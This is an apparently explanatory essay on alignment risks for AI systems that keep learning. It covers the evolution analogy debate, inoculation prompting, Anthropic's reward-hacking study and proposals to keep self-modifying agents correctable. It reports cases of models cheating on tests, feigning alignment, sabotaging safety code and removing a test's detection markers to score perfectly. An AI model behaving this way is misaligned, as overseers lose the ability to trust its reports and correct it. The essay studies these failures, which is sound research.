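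Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts the human outcome but denies that it tells us anything about AI. Genes set up a brain that learns and the rewards it learns from, but they do not set a person's behaviour. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, and for most of history nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Culture then began to preserve some of it, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution does. In Pope's view, human ability jumped because this loss ended, and AI training has no comparable loss to end.

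Pope's separate argument about aims is that people today are new learners who grew up on different data, rather than ancestral humans moved to a new environment. Comparing the two groups therefore means comparing two training runs, not one finished model in two settings. In a later discussion, Pope compared evolution to an outer loop that searches for a reward function F, such that learners trained on F score well on some other measure C. If F rewards only things that correlated with C in the old environment, new learners in a new environment will predictably drift away from C. He argues that to repeat this, developers would have to reward an inner learner for something unrelated to human values, give it a billion times more optimization than the outer loop, and never intervene.

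Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that these conditions are far stricter than necessary. He argues that an inner learner needs only enough of an advantage to escape effective control, not a billionfold one. He adds that people would have been reassured if humans consciously pursued fitness, so the fact that they don't must be some reason for concern.

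Pope replied that an outcome is evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose the human outcome was certain if learning systems have a general tendency to diverge, and half as likely if they don't. Observing it then doubles the odds that the tendency exists. But if special features of evolution made the outcome nearly certain even without a general tendency, observing it barely changes those odds. Pope's mechanism is plausible enough to weaken the evidence, but he would need to be very confident in it to dismiss the evidence entirely.

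The differences he points out also weaken some conclusions much more than others.

| How evolution differs from AI training | What the difference weakens | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what an animal learns dies with it | The prediction of a sudden jump in ability | The possibility of a wrong aim |
| Modern humans learn from scratch in a new environment | Using humans as an example of a finished model on new inputs | Concern about systems that go on learning after release |
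| Genes shape a learning process, while AI training usually sets the model's weights directly | The comparison with ordinary training | The comparison with outer loops that train a way of learning |
| Developers can choose the reward and intervene | The expectation of a divergence as large as the human one | Wrong aims that behave well whenever someone checks |

The third difference mostly disappears for learned learners, which is why it matters most for them. DiscoRL's outer loop shapes an update rule that new agents then use to learn in new environments, which is fairly close to Pope's description of evolution. The scale is still very different, because outer loops for learned optimizers usually score runs far shorter than a human lifetime of learning. Pope also cites Raghu and colleagues' results on MAML as a sign that large inner loops are inefficient, but those tasks needed only fixed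 features, so the results provide little evidence about learners that must adapt for a lifetime.

None of this affects the red-door example, which depends only on ambiguous data and an unhelpful bias. Experiments on AI systems are a better guide to how often the two occur together.

### Steering what a model learns from the same data

In October 2025, two groups of researchers described such a method in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a language model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. These data do not show which habit the designer wants. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it afterwards, only the capitals became a default, and the model answered in English.

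The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. With the usual log loss, the push toward an answer with probability p is proportional to 1 − p. If, for example, the model would use Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues applied the idea to unwanted behaviour. One of their datasets contained programs written only to pass the given tests. Training a model on this dataset with an instruction to write such programs made it less likely to write them later without the instruction. Across their experiments, instructions that produced the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to prevent it better afterwards.

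Anthropic tested the method in reinforcement learning in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending a program early with a success signal. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these cheats. Exploiting a flawed score this way is called reward hacking.

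As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. After standard safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations, but the problems remained in tasks where it acted by itself.

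The researchers then repeated the training with one added line telling the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The tasks and rewards were the same, so the added line must have changed what the model generalised from them. Preventing the cheating, or making the safety training more varied, also reduced the wider misbehaviour.

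*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model which learns to exploit one evaluator may acquire a general strategy of gaming evaluators. But in these results the added line made a difference even though the model cheated as much as before, so what the cheating implied in context seems to matter more than the cheating itself. A model that cheats against instructions may be learning that it is the kind of system that ignores what people want.

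Anthropic's researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and picked tasks that allowed them, so their figures do not show how often this happens in normal training. They measured behaviour, and nobody has shown that the model was searching for plans according to an objective of its own. An inoculated model can still cheat, and may do so when a prompt encourages it. The most important limit for lifelong adaptation is that whoever writes the instruction has to know which bad habit the model will learn from the data. That is possible for a dataset someone has already inspected, but much harder for the data a deployed system will encounter over the next year.

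### When a system changes its own situation

Like a model with fixed weights, a lifelong learner can meet unfamiliar situations, but it can also create them. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and instead imagines a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them sensible drives such as a taste for sugar, checks that they behave well in Africa, and leaves. When she returns, they have invented ice cream, contraception and video games. Without needing any outside change, they created options she had never tested by generating ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them.

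The red-door agent could do the same. Its aim is harmless while doors are the only red things. If it learns to make red paint, it can achieve its aim without achieving its designers' aim, even though it is still in the same maze.

Byrnes also gives the optimists' answer, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge. They argue that knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a plague can still firmly oppose making one, so an AI could learn preferences about things nobody can do yet. Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI's motivation stays intact as its concepts change. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) treats the amount of supervision as the main issue, which seems right, since developers don't have to be absent as Ev was for 100,000 years. But supervision has to keep up with the learner as it changes, and present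 methods mostly assume that it doesn't change.

Developers usually train a base model, adjust it using feedback from people or other models, test the result and release it. Many of these techniques depend on a single base model that does not change. If the model keeps learning after release, the test results apply to an earlier version, and later learning may undo the adjustments. Stephanie Chan, who led the 2022 study of how training data produce in-context learning, makes this point in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025).

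Chan connects the problem to catastrophic forgetting and to the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which revising one belief can require revising others. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, training on coding tasks changed how the model described its goals. After training a model on one subject, a developer therefore needs to retest it on others too.

Even rare damage adds up over many updates. Suppose each update has a one in 1,000 chance of spoiling some tested behaviour, independently of the others. After 1,000 updates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has done so. A developer could retest the model regularly and return to an earlier version when it fails. That would work for one shared model with occasional updates, but it would be expensive for millions of separately updated copies. It would also catch only the problems that the tests cover.

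### Learning quickly toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove a theorem about what happens when a system keeps improving by a faulty test. In their model, each individual chooses action a with probability f and action b otherwise. Action a succeeds in a fraction p of generations and b succeeds in the rest, and only individuals who chose the successful action reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if f equals p, because a lineage that always makes the same choice dies out the first time the other action succeeds. The growth it loses by choosing differently is

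$$R_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

This "growth regret" is the same divergence that measured a coin predictor's extra loss. The best behaviour then changes permanently from one value of p to another, and the question is how fast the lineage adapts. In each generation the agent creates several variants of itself, keeps the one that an evaluator judges closest to the target, and learns a little more in the same direction.

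This works very well if the evaluator has the right target. In simulations where the best value rose from 0.4 to 0.6, natural selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the regret. Selection with inherited learning took 22 generations, and an agent that also tried ten variants per generation took 3.9.

The theorem covers the case where the evaluator has the wrong target. The agent still improves at the same long-run rate by the evaluator's measure, and more variants still speed up that improvement, but it settles at a permanent loss by the true measure. The table, which does not come from Lo and Zhao, applies the regret formula to an agent that starts at 0.4 when the best value is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.7.

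| The agent's behaviour, f | Regret by the evaluator's measure | True regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.184 | 0.081 |
| 0.50 | 0.082 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.023 |

The agent's measured and real performance both improve until it reaches 0.6. After that, its measured performance keeps improving while its real performance declines. Early success on a faulty test is therefore weak evidence that further learning will help.

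The population as a whole does recover, because a few individuals already had the right behaviour and eventually outgrow the rest. In the long run, the population's regret falls at the rate 2R, where R is the agent's permanent loss. It halves about every 15 generations with a target of 0.7, but only about every 1,650 with a target of 0.61, because the better lineage then has such a small advantage.

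The theorem nearly assumes that the agent arrives at the wrong target, since every variant and every learning step moves toward it. Its substantive results are about the rates and the recovery. It also assumes two possible actions, one change in the environment, and an evaluator that never improves. Someone who expects developers to notice and correct their tests could reasonably object to the last assumption. The recovery is no more certain, because it needs a rival that already behaves correctly and a selection process that responds to true results, and a single deployed model may have neither.

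In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of outer alignment. The agent pursues what its evaluator rewards, so a correct evaluator would fix the problem, but it would not necessarily fix an agent that aims at red objects. Lo and Zhao mention a real example of the failure they describe, from a system whose agents rewrite their own code. One agent earned a perfect score for not inventing tool results by removing the markers the test used to detect invented ones.

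### Staying open to correction

If nobody can write a perfect test in advance, a lifelong learner must remain correctable when someone finds a mistake. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, propose making this a safety condition for agents that can modify themselves. They call an agent teachable if, after any changes it is allowed to make to itself, it can still take in new human information, including corrections and new goals, and apply it generally. An agent that keeps updating may still fail this condition if corrections no longer have much effect.

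An agent could become less teachable without rebelling. It might drop a concept such as consent because the concept does not help its score, respond less strongly to corrections, or reject changes that would make it easier to teach. Wang and colleagues argue that optimizing for a score can encourage all three, since corrections sometimes lower the score. They treat loss of plasticity as evidence that a network can stay competent while becoming harder to change.

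Their experiment is very small. They trained the same classifier for a shorter and a longer time, then gave both versions the same correction. Accuracy before the correction was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. On held-out examples, the correction improved accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the version trained for less time and 0.44 in the other. The reported spread around each improvement is more than 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The classifier also never modified itself, so the experiment at most shows an effect of longer training. The researchers present it as an illustration, and the case for teachability depends on their argument.

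Some of the proposals are practical anyway. A developer can apply a fixed set of corrections at intervals and measure whether the model's behaviour changes on related cases it has not seen. The agent could be required to pass two checks before it changes itself, one for performance and one for teachability, and could keep some capacity that only corrections can use. The checks have to be outside the agent's control, because otherwise it could rewrite or remove them.

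Wang and colleagues also consider the objection that strict limits on what an agent can do are safer. They accept that limits are necessary, but answer that limits on present actions do not guarantee that the agent will respond to later corrections. They respond to the objection that continual learning already studies this problem by saying that the field usually treats the learning rule as fixed, whereas a self-modifying agent may change it. Critics might also say that reserving capacity reduces performance too much, and Wang and colleagues accept that it does reduce performance.

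A harder problem is that a learner that readily accepts corrections can also learn harmful lessons from a malicious user or a faulty reward, as the model in Anthropic's experiment did. Its designers would want it to keep its good habits under pressure and give up its bad ones when someone with authority asks. An outer loop could train for this by giving the learner a long series of tasks with both genuine and misleading corrections, and scoring it on which ones it adopts. But the learner could find a shortcut for recognising genuine corrections too.
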